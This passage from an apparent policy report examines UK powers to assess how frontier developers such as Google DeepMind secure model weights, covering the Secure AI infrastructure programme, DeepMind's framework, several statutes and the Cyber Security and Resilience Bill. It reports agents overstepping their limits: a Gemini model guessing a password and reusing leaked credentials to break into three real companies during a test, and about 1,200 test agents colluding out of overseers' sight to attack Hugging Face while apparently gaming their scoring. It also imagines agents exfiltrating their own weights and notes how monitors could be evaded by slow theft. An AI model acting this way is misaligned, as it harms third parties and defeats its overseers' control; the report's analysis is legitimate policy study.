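The amount of data crossing these links is a poor warning sign, since weights and intermediate results cross them during normal work. A better monitor would track which machines belong to each job and raise an alarm when an outside machine joins in or when data moves towards an exit. Because a company's monitoring policy shows only that someone is supposed to be watching, an assessor could send a decoy file along an unusual route and time how long the security team took to notice.

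Nobody could keep a full record of this traffic for long. The monitor would have to sample it or record only the sender, recipient and volume, and a thief who took the weights slowly could stay below its threshold. Monitoring also conflicts with confidential computing, because a monitor on the link can't inspect the contents if the accelerators encrypt what they send each other. The programme lists both areas but gives no way to reconcile them.

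### What has happened since

Some respondents have published their answers, including the consortium, the security firm CrowdStrike (2026) and HackerOne (*Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information*, 2026), which runs schemes in which outside researchers report flaws to companies. Suppliers like these can tell officials what is on the market, but they know less than developers do about how developers store their weights.

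No summary of the responses, pilot or contract appears to be public. In May 2026, the web page for *Secure AI infrastructure* still showed no update since the launch. The government may have continued the work privately, which would be reasonable for a programme that involves GCHQ.

In July the programme lost DSIT, one of its three partners, and the UK government's fact sheet on the department's abolition does not name a new owner for the programme. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the department's break-up a mistake that would make coordination much harder, and a jointly run programme seems clearly at risk.

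The government has funded related work. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, included £18 million for hardware security research, with special attention to memory security and to CHERI, a British processor design that eliminates whole classes of software flaw. This could remove some of an intruder's routes to the weights, but it would not show an assessor where the copies are. In the autumn Budget, the government announced more than £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the trade association techUK. techUK's list of highlights does not include the weights programme, although AISI could perhaps spend some of its new money on it.

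In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain could draw on its history of chip design to develop AI verification, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Attestation would fit that description well. He presented verification as something for the future, nine months after the government had asked industry about attestation.

### The Code of Practice and the European standard

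The government already had a list of security measures for AI developers. In 2024 it proposed a voluntary code and then a global standard based on it. The proposal received 123 responses, according to UK Parliament. The draft code drew on guidelines that the NCSC had published in November 2023 with agencies from 18 countries, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The final AI Cyber Security Code of Practice appeared in January 2025, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. A minister told UK Parliament (2026) that the standard sets baseline requirements for those who develop and deploy AI.

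Several of the Code's provisions concern weights. Developers are to keep an inventory of their assets, including models, and to protect weights proportionately where they could be confidential. They should also control access to models and training systems, keep development environments separate, and limit uses of public interfaces that could help someone copy a model. The Code recommends that independent testers with relevant skills carry out security testing.

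These are sound precautions, but "proportionate" lets each developer decide how much protection its weights need. A start-up with a modest chatbot and a company whose model can break into hardened networks could both claim to comply. The Code and the standard set a minimum for the whole industry, while the research programme is meant to find protection against the most sophisticated attackers. Neither text requires any of the five technologies.

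No British body is publicly known to certify frontier developers against the Code or the standard. A private firm could offer to check a developer against EN 304 223, since the text is public, but the developer would have to agree. The government hoped that following the Code would help companies stand out from their competitors, which is difficult if anyone can claim to follow it. In its response to the 2024 proposals, techUK pointed out that an earlier voluntary code on the security of connected products became law because too few companies followed it.

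### Whether audits should wait for the technology

The research programme, like the Code, leaves every decision about access to the developer. Companies could ignore the call for information without penalty, and answering it did not commit them to allowing visits. Officials might respond that useful audits need better technology first.

RAND judged that no company could reach Security Level 5 (SL5) in 2024, and an auditor doesn't need to spend months inside a developer to confirm it. The auditor's report would also be useful to anyone trying to steal the weights. With attestation and a log of released keys, an auditor could learn more while seeing less of the company's network, and could check daily instead of yearly. That might make access easier to negotiate with Washington, because a signed hash reveals almost nothing about the layout of a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International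 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that another party must be able to verify the security of weights, and that developers should start early because protection against the most capable states could take many years.

But if the research takes many years, officials who wait for it will know very little about developers' security in the meantime. Developers would need no new technology to fix much of what an auditor would find. A company can delete a forgotten copy of its weights immediately. CBEST testers keep finding weak passwords and excessive access rights at banks, and the remedies for these have been known for decades.

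Audits would also help the researchers choose what to work on, since they can't learn which weaknesses are common from five unclassified pages per respondent. If inspectors found that the three developers they visited had all lost track of copies made for experiments, the programme should fund controls on keys before work on side-channels. If the copies were in order but any cloud administrator could read the servers' memory, confidential computing should come first. Inspections would also increase demand for these protections. The consortium told the government that regulation increasingly leads organisations to buy them, and a developer that nobody inspects has less reason to pay for a slower and more awkward cluster.

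The case for auditing now is therefore strong up to about SL3, where companies mostly need to apply known measures consistently. The case for waiting is stronger at SL4, because RAND's benchmark for that level includes confidential computing and hardware limits on output, and an auditor can't certify protections that don't yet work across a whole cluster.

The promised pilots could test the technologies and also help officials learn something about how developers protect their weights. If a developer let officials try the technologies on one of its own clusters, the officials would have to learn how it stores and moves its weights in order to install anything. But a "controlled environment" might equally be a government laboratory, or part of the £750 million public supercomputer in the hardware plan. A pilot there could show officials whether the technology works, but not how any developer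 protects its weights.

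## What UK agencies can require of Google DeepMind without new legislation

British agencies may not have more power over Google DeepMind than over OpenAI or Anthropic. Although its headquarters are in London, its parent company is American, and it has not said where it keeps the weights of its Gemini models. The NCSC can request its cooperation but cannot require it. Existing laws let some other British authorities demand information from a company like this, and even test its equipment, but Parliament made those laws for other purposes.

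### A London laboratory with a Californian owner

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California, to form Google DeepMind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, according to City AM's *Google DeepMind partners with the government on AI innovation*. The contracting party in its agreement with the British government is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, according to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025).

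Google DeepMind has its head office in Britain but is controlled largely from abroad, so The Indian Express was only partly right when it described Britain in October 2026 as "not home to any major AI developers".

Google publishes little about where its models are. In its technical report on the first Gemini models, it said that it had trained the largest one across several data centres, but not where they were. Its newest frontier model is Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. A summary of Google's account of the training, in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, names the chips (Google's own TPUs) and the software but gives no location. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire in 2025 and may serve Gemini from there, but it has not said whether the building holds a full set of weights.

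DeepMind's researchers in London don't need a local copy of a model's weights, because they can run experiments on a cluster in another country and read the results without the weights entering the UK. In that case, officials who searched the London office would find the researchers' laptops and logins but not the model.

British law can often require a company to produce material it controls, even if the material is held abroad. An order served on the British company might therefore have some effect if DeepMind's London engineers administer the system that stores the model weights. If only staff in California can grant access, the British company could truthfully reply that it has nothing to hand over. Google has not published how it divides authority over access between London and California.

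The parent company must also obey American law. In June 2026, according to TechCentral, the US commerce secretary placed two Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight. The US government might react the same way if a British inspector wanted access to Google's weights.

### What DeepMind has promised about security

Google DeepMind sets out its security commitments in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest on the company's website in July. The framework defines "critical capability levels", which are model abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions, and recommends a security level for each.

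| A model reaches the threshold if it... | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Helps people with low or medium resources cause severe additional harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause severe additional harm | 2+ |
| Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe additional harm (exploratory) | 2+ |
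| Has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

DeepMind added Level 2+ to RAND's scale. It consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, a search of training data for signs of tampering, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

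DeepMind takes its security level numbers from RAND, but says in a footnote that it has adopted RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. This is a fair way to use the scale, because RAND warned against using those measures as a compliance regime. But an assessor could not hold DeepMind to RAND's list of measures for SL3.

The British government would have more reason to object to DeepMind's choice of which attackers to defend against. The company accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyber attacks, but it recommends only Level 2+ security for such a model. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Only the last threshold in the table calls for Level 4, the lowest level that RAND designed to stop the standard operations of leading state hacking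 groups.

DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. But a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and publish them, and people with few resources could then download them. DeepMind says its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, which would make such a theft less likely, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

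DeepMind judges its own compliance through its "appropriate governance function". It can also proceed without the recommended level if it considers its security adequate for some other reason, such as that other developers protect similar models no better. There is some sense in this, because an attacker who can steal a similar model from a less secure developer gains little from stealing Google's. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least secure one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them, which is a good argument for a common rule. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new Level 2+ but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

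DeepMind's commitment to tell governments about dangerous models is also vague. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", but it doesn't say which authorities or by when. The company says Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration testing but doesn't identify the testers or promise to share their reports.

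In October 2026 Google reported that it could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological information, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. It also could not rule out a lower, "tracked" level for stealth, meaning the ability to evade human oversight. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in a heading that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, so the model is presumably below the threshold for Level 3, and the framework would currently recommend at most Level 2+. The report's chapter on mitigations has five parts, on training, safeguards during use, account monitoring, control of the model's own actions, and trusted access. None of their titles refers to protecting stored weights.

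### The agreement of December 2025

Hassabis and Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, signed the memorandum between DeepMind and the British government, which DSIT published on 11 December 2025. It lasts 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding". DSIT no longer exists, but this probably makes little legal difference because neither side could enforce the agreement in court.

Under the memorandum, DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, and the two will exchange information on the models' capabilities, economic effects and emerging security risks. DSIT did not define priority access or say how long before a release it should begin. A separate research agreement covers shared data and joint publications. Its first topics are AI's effects on the economy and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership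 with Google DeepMind*.

In the memorandum, DeepMind also agrees to explore with the government how AI could help find and fix cyber security threats to the country's networks. The memorandum gives the government no right to examine Google's own defences. Most of the rest concerns public services and science, including a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. A minister who asked to inspect where the model weights are stored could cite the general commitment to "secure, responsible AI development", but not any specific promise.

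### The three companies that Gemini entered

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test. Irregular, an Israeli security firm that tests models for several developers, had asked it to obtain information from a fictional company. A misconfiguration gave the model internet access, and a real company had the same name as the fictional one. In one run the model guessed a password and got into that real company's service. In two others it searched for the company's name, found login details for other companies in public repositories, and used them.

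Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told The Wall Street Journal the model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real service. Google did not consider this misalignment, and it decided not to make the incident public because the companies had suffered no harm. It did inform the companies, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that it also notified authorities, which the newspaper does not name. The public learned of the break-ins in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular said it had told the affected developers in late July, so Google may have known for less than two months.

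Google decided for itself whether the public should know about this security failure. The incident isn't evidence of how well Google protects its weights, because the model never got close to where they are stored. But Google would probably have a similar choice about disclosure after some thefts of weights, because British rules on reporting incidents mainly cover interrupted services and personal data, and a theft of weights might involve neither.

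### Hassabis's plan for an American standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a new American body to test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. TechCentral reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, models would later have to pass them before being sold in the United States, wherever the developer was based.

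The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of America's communications regulator, objected to the voluntary stage because, without penalties, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

The proposed tests cover what models can do, including in cyber attacks, biology and deception. As TechCentral describes the plan, no one would inspect the networks and buildings that hold the weights. The board would include people from industry, the US government and the open-source community, with no mention of a British seat. An American certificate for each model might give DeepMind even less reason to agree to a second examination in London, although the certificate wouldn't cover the security of the weights.

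### GCHQ may advise

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, whose functions are set out in section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. Section 3(1)(a) covers intelligence work, including interference with equipment. Section 3(1)(b) covers "advice and assistance" on languages, cryptography and "other matters relating to the protection of information". GCHQ may give this help to the government and, where it thinks fit, to other organisations in Britain or abroad.

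GCHQ could use its advisory function to offer DeepMind advice now, without any preliminary step, whether the model weights are in California or Hertfordshire. But section 3 does not require the company to respond, admit anyone or follow the advice.

Under section 5 of the same Act, a minister can issue a warrant that makes it lawful for GCHQ to enter or interfere with property. But the warrant must assist one of GCHQ's functions under section 3(1)(a), and advising on how to protect information falls under section 3(1)(b). This wording suggests that ministers can't use a section 5 warrant simply to let the NCSC check a company's security, though no court appears to have considered the question.

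### Cloud services and search engines

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 offer the clearest route to an actual test. They apply to medium-sized and large providers of cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces. A provider based abroad that offers these services in Britain must nominate a British representative. The regulator is the Information Commissioner, who is better known for enforcing data protection law. (The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for an Information Commission to take over the Commissioner's work.)

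The Regulations define a cloud service as one that gives access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Google Cloud fits that definition. According to thezvi, Google also plans to offer Argon in AI Mode, part of its search engine. That would give the regulator a second possible basis for acting. In either case, the legal duty falls on the company that provides the service, which may not be DeepMind.

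The provider must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems it relies on to provide the service. Much of the text concerns keeping the service running, but the definition of security also includes the "confidentiality of stored or transmitted or processed data". The Regulations would therefore seem to cover a theft of weights from a server that handles British customers' requests, even if the service never stopped.

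The Commissioner can demand information by notice, and can carry out an inspection or appoint someone else to do it. An inspector may enter business premises, examine documents and equipment, and conduct tests or direct the company to conduct them. The Commissioner could presumably appoint an NCSC-assured testing firm. The maximum fine is £17 million, roughly half an hour of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, which totalled $350 billion.

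An inspection must concern the regulated service, so the Commissioner could justify examining a server in Hertfordshire that runs Gemini for British cloud customers. Examining a research cluster on a separate network would be much harder to justify, because no British customer relies on it. If Google uses the same storage and access controls for both, the Commissioner could argue that they form part of one system. The Regulations don't give an inspector a practical way to enter a building in another country. This analysis covers the Regulations without the changes proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

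### Personal data

The same regulator has stronger powers under data protection law. Article 32 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security "appropriate to the risk". Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can serve an assessment notice, which may require a company to let officials into its premises, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it handles data. The 2025 Act also lets the Commissioner make the company pay for a report by an approved expert.

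If the company disobeys the notice, a judge can issue a warrant. Officials can then "inspect, examine, operate and test any equipment" on the premises that the company uses to process personal data. The maximum fine for disobeying the notice is £17.5 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue, 4% would be about $14 billion.

This law covers the weights directly only if they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its opinion doesn't bind Britain, but the reasoning is sensible. If someone can get a model to reproduce a private person's address, the address must be encoded somewhere in the weights. The servers that run Gemini also process customers' questions, which often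 contain personal data, so the law covers how Google protects those questions even if the weights contain none. Inspecting those protections could reveal a good deal about how Google protects a model on the same machines.

A past case involving DeepMind shows that the regulator may act against an organisation other than the one the security agencies are interested in. In 2017 it ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app. It required the trust, which was responsible for the data, to commission an outside audit.

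The regulator can pursue foreign companies, but slowly. It fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because it found that the law did not cover Clearview's work. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator on that point only in October 2025, more than three years after the fine, which is long enough for a developer to rebuild its whole cluster.

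### Investment screening

Ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to review certain deals that might threaten national security. The Act's definition of an asset covers "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, and gives source code, algorithms and software as examples. An asset abroad also counts if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or to supply goods or services to people there. Gemini's weights would almost certainly qualify, although this is an inference.

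But ministers can review a deal only if someone gains control of a company or acquires a right to use or direct an asset. Google's possession of its own weights doesn't count, and neither does theft, because a thief acquires no legal right to what he steals. Ministers also can't review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the power doesn't cover deals completed before 12 November 2020.

If Google licensed Gemini's weights to another company, or sold part of DeepMind, ministers could demand information about the deal and attach conditions, such as security audits. The conditions would have to address the risk created by that deal, so a deal over one model would not justify a general inspection of Google's security.

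### Investigatory powers

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has the broadest wording. Section 252 lets a minister give a telecommunications operator in Britain a "national security notice", which orders it to take "such specified steps as the Secretary of State considers necessary". A senior judge acting as a Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice. Google meets the Act's broad definition of an operator because it runs services such as Gmail, but it is less clear whether DeepMind is an operator in its own right.

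Such a notice can require an operator to help an intelligence service carry out its functions more effectively. GCHQ is an intelligence service, and one of its functions is advising people how to protect information, so a minister could argue that Google must help the NCSC test the weight store. The wording allows this argument, but it is a bold inference. A court might well hold that Parliament gave GCHQ a power to advise those who want advice, and did not intend a general clause to give it inspection powers. In 2021 the High Court read section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act narrowly, ruling that it did not allow general warrants to interfere with large, loosely defined groups of computers.

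A company that receives a notice cannot disclose it without permission, so the government may have used section 252 in unexpected ways without the public knowing.

The 2016 Act also lets GCHQ get a warrant to interfere with equipment to obtain communications or other information. A minister must consider the warrant necessary on a ground such as national security, and must consider whether less intrusive means would work. If a foreign intelligence service were already inside Google's network, GCHQ might have a good case for a warrant to watch that service. A routine test of Google's defences would be much harder to justify. Because the operation would be secret, it also wouldn't oblige Google to fix any weaknesses GCHQ found.

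A third power, the technical capability notice, requires operators to maintain the ability to comply with warrants. It doesn't authorise security inspections, but its reported use against Apple shows how the US government may respond to British demands under this Act. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly used such a notice to demand access to encrypted data that Apple held for its customers. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud storage encryption from British users, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. A demand to examine Gemini's weights could meet at least as much resistance.

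### If the company declines

Suppose Google keeps its main copy of the Gemini weights in the United States and a second in Hertfordshire to serve British customers. The NCSC asks to run a simulated attack on both. Google declines, saying that every outsider with access adds risk, and offers a two-page summary of its own penetration tests instead.

The NCSC could accept the summary, ask for more detail or tell ministers that it isn't satisfied. It could not start the test without Google's consent, because its testers would risk committing offences under the Computer Misuse Act. AISI could keep testing Argon under the voluntary arrangements, but the memorandum gives it no grounds to demand to inspect the store. It might also prefer to stay out of the dispute to protect its access to the next model.

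Officials could then take their concerns to the Information Commissioner, who is independent and doesn't have to act on them. If the Commissioner agreed there was a problem, the simplest first step would be to send an information notice to the provider of Google Cloud. The Commissioner could use it to ask who can access the servers in Hertfordshire, when they were last tested, and how Google encrypts the files on them. Google would risk a fine if it ignored the notice. It could appeal to a tribunal against the fine or a later enforcement notice, but not against the information notice.

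If the answers were poor, the Commissioner could order an inspection and appoint a specialist to carry out tests. The specialist might find, for example, that an administrator's account in Hertfordshire also gives access to the main store in America. The specialist could not log in to that store, because doing so would go beyond the inspection and might break American law. The Commissioner could require Google to fix the weakness in the British service and could share the finding with GCHQ where national security required it.

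Data protection law would give the Commissioner a stronger threat because its fines are much larger, but the inspection would have to concern personal data. The Commissioner would be abusing the law by claiming to protect customers' questions when the real aim was to give the NCSC's testers access to the weights. Google's lawyers would quickly point this out to the tribunal.

Ministers could not use the National Security and Investment Act because there would be no deal to review. They could consider a national security notice, but they would have to persuade a Judicial Commissioner that compelling a test was proportionate when the company had offered to discuss its security. Evidence that a hostile state was trying to steal Gemini would strengthen their case considerably, but Google would probably then want the NCSC's help anyway.

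The government could also bargain as a customer. It has discussed a "Gemini for Government" service with Google, and a department could refuse to sign a contract without a right to test the servers that hold the model. Google might agree, since cloud companies are used to negotiating audits with large customers. But such a contract would normally cover only the servers used for that department's service. To test the model's main store in the United States, the NCSC would still need Google's permission.

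## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its clause on AI

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would let British regulators supervise more companies and impose much larger fines. In October 2026 the government added a proposal on incidents involving AI agents, which one critic described as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. The Bill could bring some of a frontier developer's computers under a British regulator's supervision. But because its purpose is to keep essential services running, it gives regulators only limited power over stored model weights. The Bill had not become law by early December 2026.

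### Who the Bill would regulate

Ministers introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It amends the 2018 Regulations that already cover essential services and cloud providers. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says the Bill aims to protect services that people rely on, such as electricity, water and the NHS.

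As introduced, the Bill adds four groups to the companies that regulators supervise.

| Group | Who is covered | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Sites with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business | Ofcom, the communications regulator, jointly with ministers |
| Managed service providers | Medium-sized and large firms that run or look after other organisations' IT | The Information Commission |
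| Large load controllers | Firms that can control at least 300 megawatts of demand from smart appliances | Ofgem, the energy regulator, jointly with ministers |
| Critical suppliers | Suppliers of any size that a regulator designates | The regulator of the supplier's customer |

The data-centre thresholds are low for AI. If each accelerator and its share of the server drew 1.5 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), one megawatt would power about 670 accelerators and ten megawatts about 6,700. Any cluster in Britain that could train a frontier model would be well above both thresholds.

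However, the service the Bill regulates at these sites is the housing of computers, meaning the building, its power and cooling, and its physical security. Ofcom could check whether a thief could walk into the server hall or a hacker could switch off the cooling, but it would have much less reason to ask which of a tenant's researchers can load a model. A developer that owned its British data centre would be responsible for both the housing and access to its models, but the regulated service would still be the housing.

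Some of what developers sell is closer to the work of managed service providers. In the Lords debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, the minister gave remote IT support and "cyber security threat management" as examples, and said such firms have deep access to their customers' systems. A developer might fit this description if it sold an AI agent that had standing access to a customer's network and monitored it for intruders, but probably not if it only offered a chatbot that answered questions.

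### Information, inspections and fines

Regulators could demand information from companies in the new groups, inspect them and order them to fix weaknesses. These are broadly the powers the Information Commissioner already has over cloud providers. Regulators could also recover the full cost of this work from the companies, according to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. A developer covered by the Bill might therefore pay for its own inspection, whereas taxpayers fund AISI.

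A company that suffers a significant incident would have to give an initial notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. Receiving these copies is the NCSC's clearest role in the Bill. The NCSC would learn about incidents sooner and more often, but the regulators would hold the powers to inspect and fine.

A theft of weights might not count as a significant incident, because the developer's service could continue as normal. In early September the government widened the range of data that companies must consider when deciding whether to report an incident (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra*). A regulated developer might have to report stolen weights if that range includes a company's own valuable files, but not if it includes only data about customers.

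The Bill would replace the current maximum fine of £17 million with two limits. For more serious breaches, such as failing to take proper security measures, the maximum would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches, it would be £10 million or 2%.

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion, the maximum penalty for a serious breach would be £400 million, because 4% of its turnover is more than the fixed maximum of £17 million. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above £425 million. A smaller company would face the fixed maximum, which for a start-up could be more than a year's revenue.

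### National security directions

Clause 43 of the Bill would also let a minister give orders to a regulated company. As introduced, the clause allows an order only if the minister considers it necessary for national security and proportionate to its aim. The minister could, for example, tell a company how to manage a system that an attacker had entered or was threatening to enter. The maximum fine for disobeying would be £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the developer in the example could be fined up to £1 billion.

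Ministers' power to give directions is the strongest power in the Bill that might apply to model weights. If the NCSC learned that a foreign intelligence service was inside a regulated developer's network, a minister could order the developer to isolate the affected machines or bring in specialists. But the power would apply only if the developer was already regulated, and only to systems connected with the regulated service. It is also better suited to responding to a particular threat than to requiring routine testing. Government amendments listed in August 2026 in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would make this clearer by describing the power as one to give directions "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests".

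MPs had trouble finding out who would check these directions. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, asked whether someone in Parliament could scrutinise even the directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister answered "Yes". Spencer later complained that a letter from the minister that month said "something slightly different", as recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). The letter described publication to Parliament as the government's "default position", which ministers can depart from. They would have an obvious reason to keep a direction about a developer's weights secret, since it might reveal both the weakness and that Britain knew about the intruder.

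### The breach of July 2026

The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and had its main opening debate in the Lords on 14 July, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. AI agents had just spent three days attacking a well-known company, but members of the Lords did not yet know this. In the debate, they complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the Bill, according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026).

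The company was Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traced it to agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The research organisation METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found similar incidents.

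This attack showed that a leading developer could lose track of what hundreds of agents were doing on its own computers, though nobody stole a frontier model. An intruder in those computers would benefit from the same inattention.

On 20 August the NCSC warned that AI agents can carry out unsanctioned activity, and that the risk grows as people give them more autonomy, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). It advised organisations to limit what agents can reach, confine them to sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitor them. Organisations should also be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The NCSC also advised making every action traceable to a particular system or user, which would have been useful at OpenAI in July. The advice was not binding, and it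 was addressed to organisations that use agents, with no special requirements for the companies that build them.

Howse reported that in early September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Such a power would let the government control who may use a dangerous model, but the government wouldn't learn from it whether the developer had secured the model against theft.

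### The October clause

On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Commons that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". His examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and properly understanding AI incidents to prevent more of them. He also said the government was planning with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. That planning needs no new law and gives neither the NCSC nor AISI any power over developers.

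The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them happening again. Some of the clause's practical effect would depend on later regulations, which ministers would write after consulting industry.

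Two accounts of the clause differ widely. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models. Smith adds that politicians could sanction companies that refused. If Smith is right, the clause comes close to providing the missing power to assess a developer's security.

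The government's factsheet of 3 November reportedly describes the clause much more narrowly, as concerning AI incidents that affect essential services. Jack Miller's *Cyber security* (2026), an opinion piece for LBC, supports the narrower description on the main point. Miller is the chief technology officer of HelmGuard, a firm that monitors AI agents, and he wanted a stronger clause. He says officials could ask for information about an incident only if it resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

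Those words support the factsheet, because they make the power depend on an incident rather than letting the government inspect any AI company whenever it likes. The Bill's definition of an incident also supports the factsheet, since it concerns harm to the computer systems behind a regulated service. If the clause uses "incident" in that sense, an official would first have to identify a British service that the agent had affected or could have affected.

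Smith may still be right about what the government could do after an incident. Suppose an AI agent running part of a British water company's network ignores its instructions and shuts down a pumping station. To find out why, investigators might need the developer's logs, an explanation of how it trained the agent, and a repeat of the failure under controlled conditions. Most of that evidence would be in the United States. So a power that applied only after incidents in Britain could still lead to demands on a foreign developer, including for tests. The two accounts partly describe different things, since the factsheet covers when the government could act and Smith covers what it could then do and to whom.

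Neither Smith nor Miller mentions a role for AISI or the NCSC. Investigators would probably want help from both, because AISI knows how to reproduce a model's bad behaviour and the NCSC knows how to trace what happened on a network.

### Four incidents under the clause

The two accounts differ most clearly in particular cases. The last column of the table below assumes the narrower reading, in which the incident must concern an essential service.

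| Incident | Has someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent? | Could the government investigate on the narrower reading? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a British pumping station against its instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Agents under test break into an American company, as in July 2026 | Yes | Probably not, unless a British essential service depended on that company |
| A developer's own agent copies the model's weights to an outside server | Yes | Probably not, if no essential service is affected |
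| A foreign spy bribes an engineer to copy the weights | No | No |

On the narrower reading, the clause would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which Miller says many people see as the reason for the clause. In that case, Britain would have had to rely on OpenAI's own report and METR's investigation, as it did in July.

The last row matters most for developers' security. States were stealing secrets through people and ordinary hacking long before AI agents existed, and such a theft involves no loss of control over an agent. The quoted trigger therefore does not cover the main danger to model weights, even on a broad reading of who must answer the government's questions.

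The third row is less clear. An agent with access to its developer's servers might copy its own weights, or another model's, to an outside machine. The government would have a strong interest in finding out how this happened. If ministers used the later regulations to extend the clause to incidents at developers, investigators would have to examine who and what could reach the weights. That is a large part of a developer security assessment, but it would take place only after the theft.

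### How a developer could become a critical supplier

Smith also argues that an AI model and its developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used the model. This route is unrelated to incidents involving agents and comes from clause 12, which the government wrote before it added anything on AI to the Bill.

A regulator must be satisfied of four things before it can designate a supplier:

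1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service, or to a regulated digital or managed service provider.
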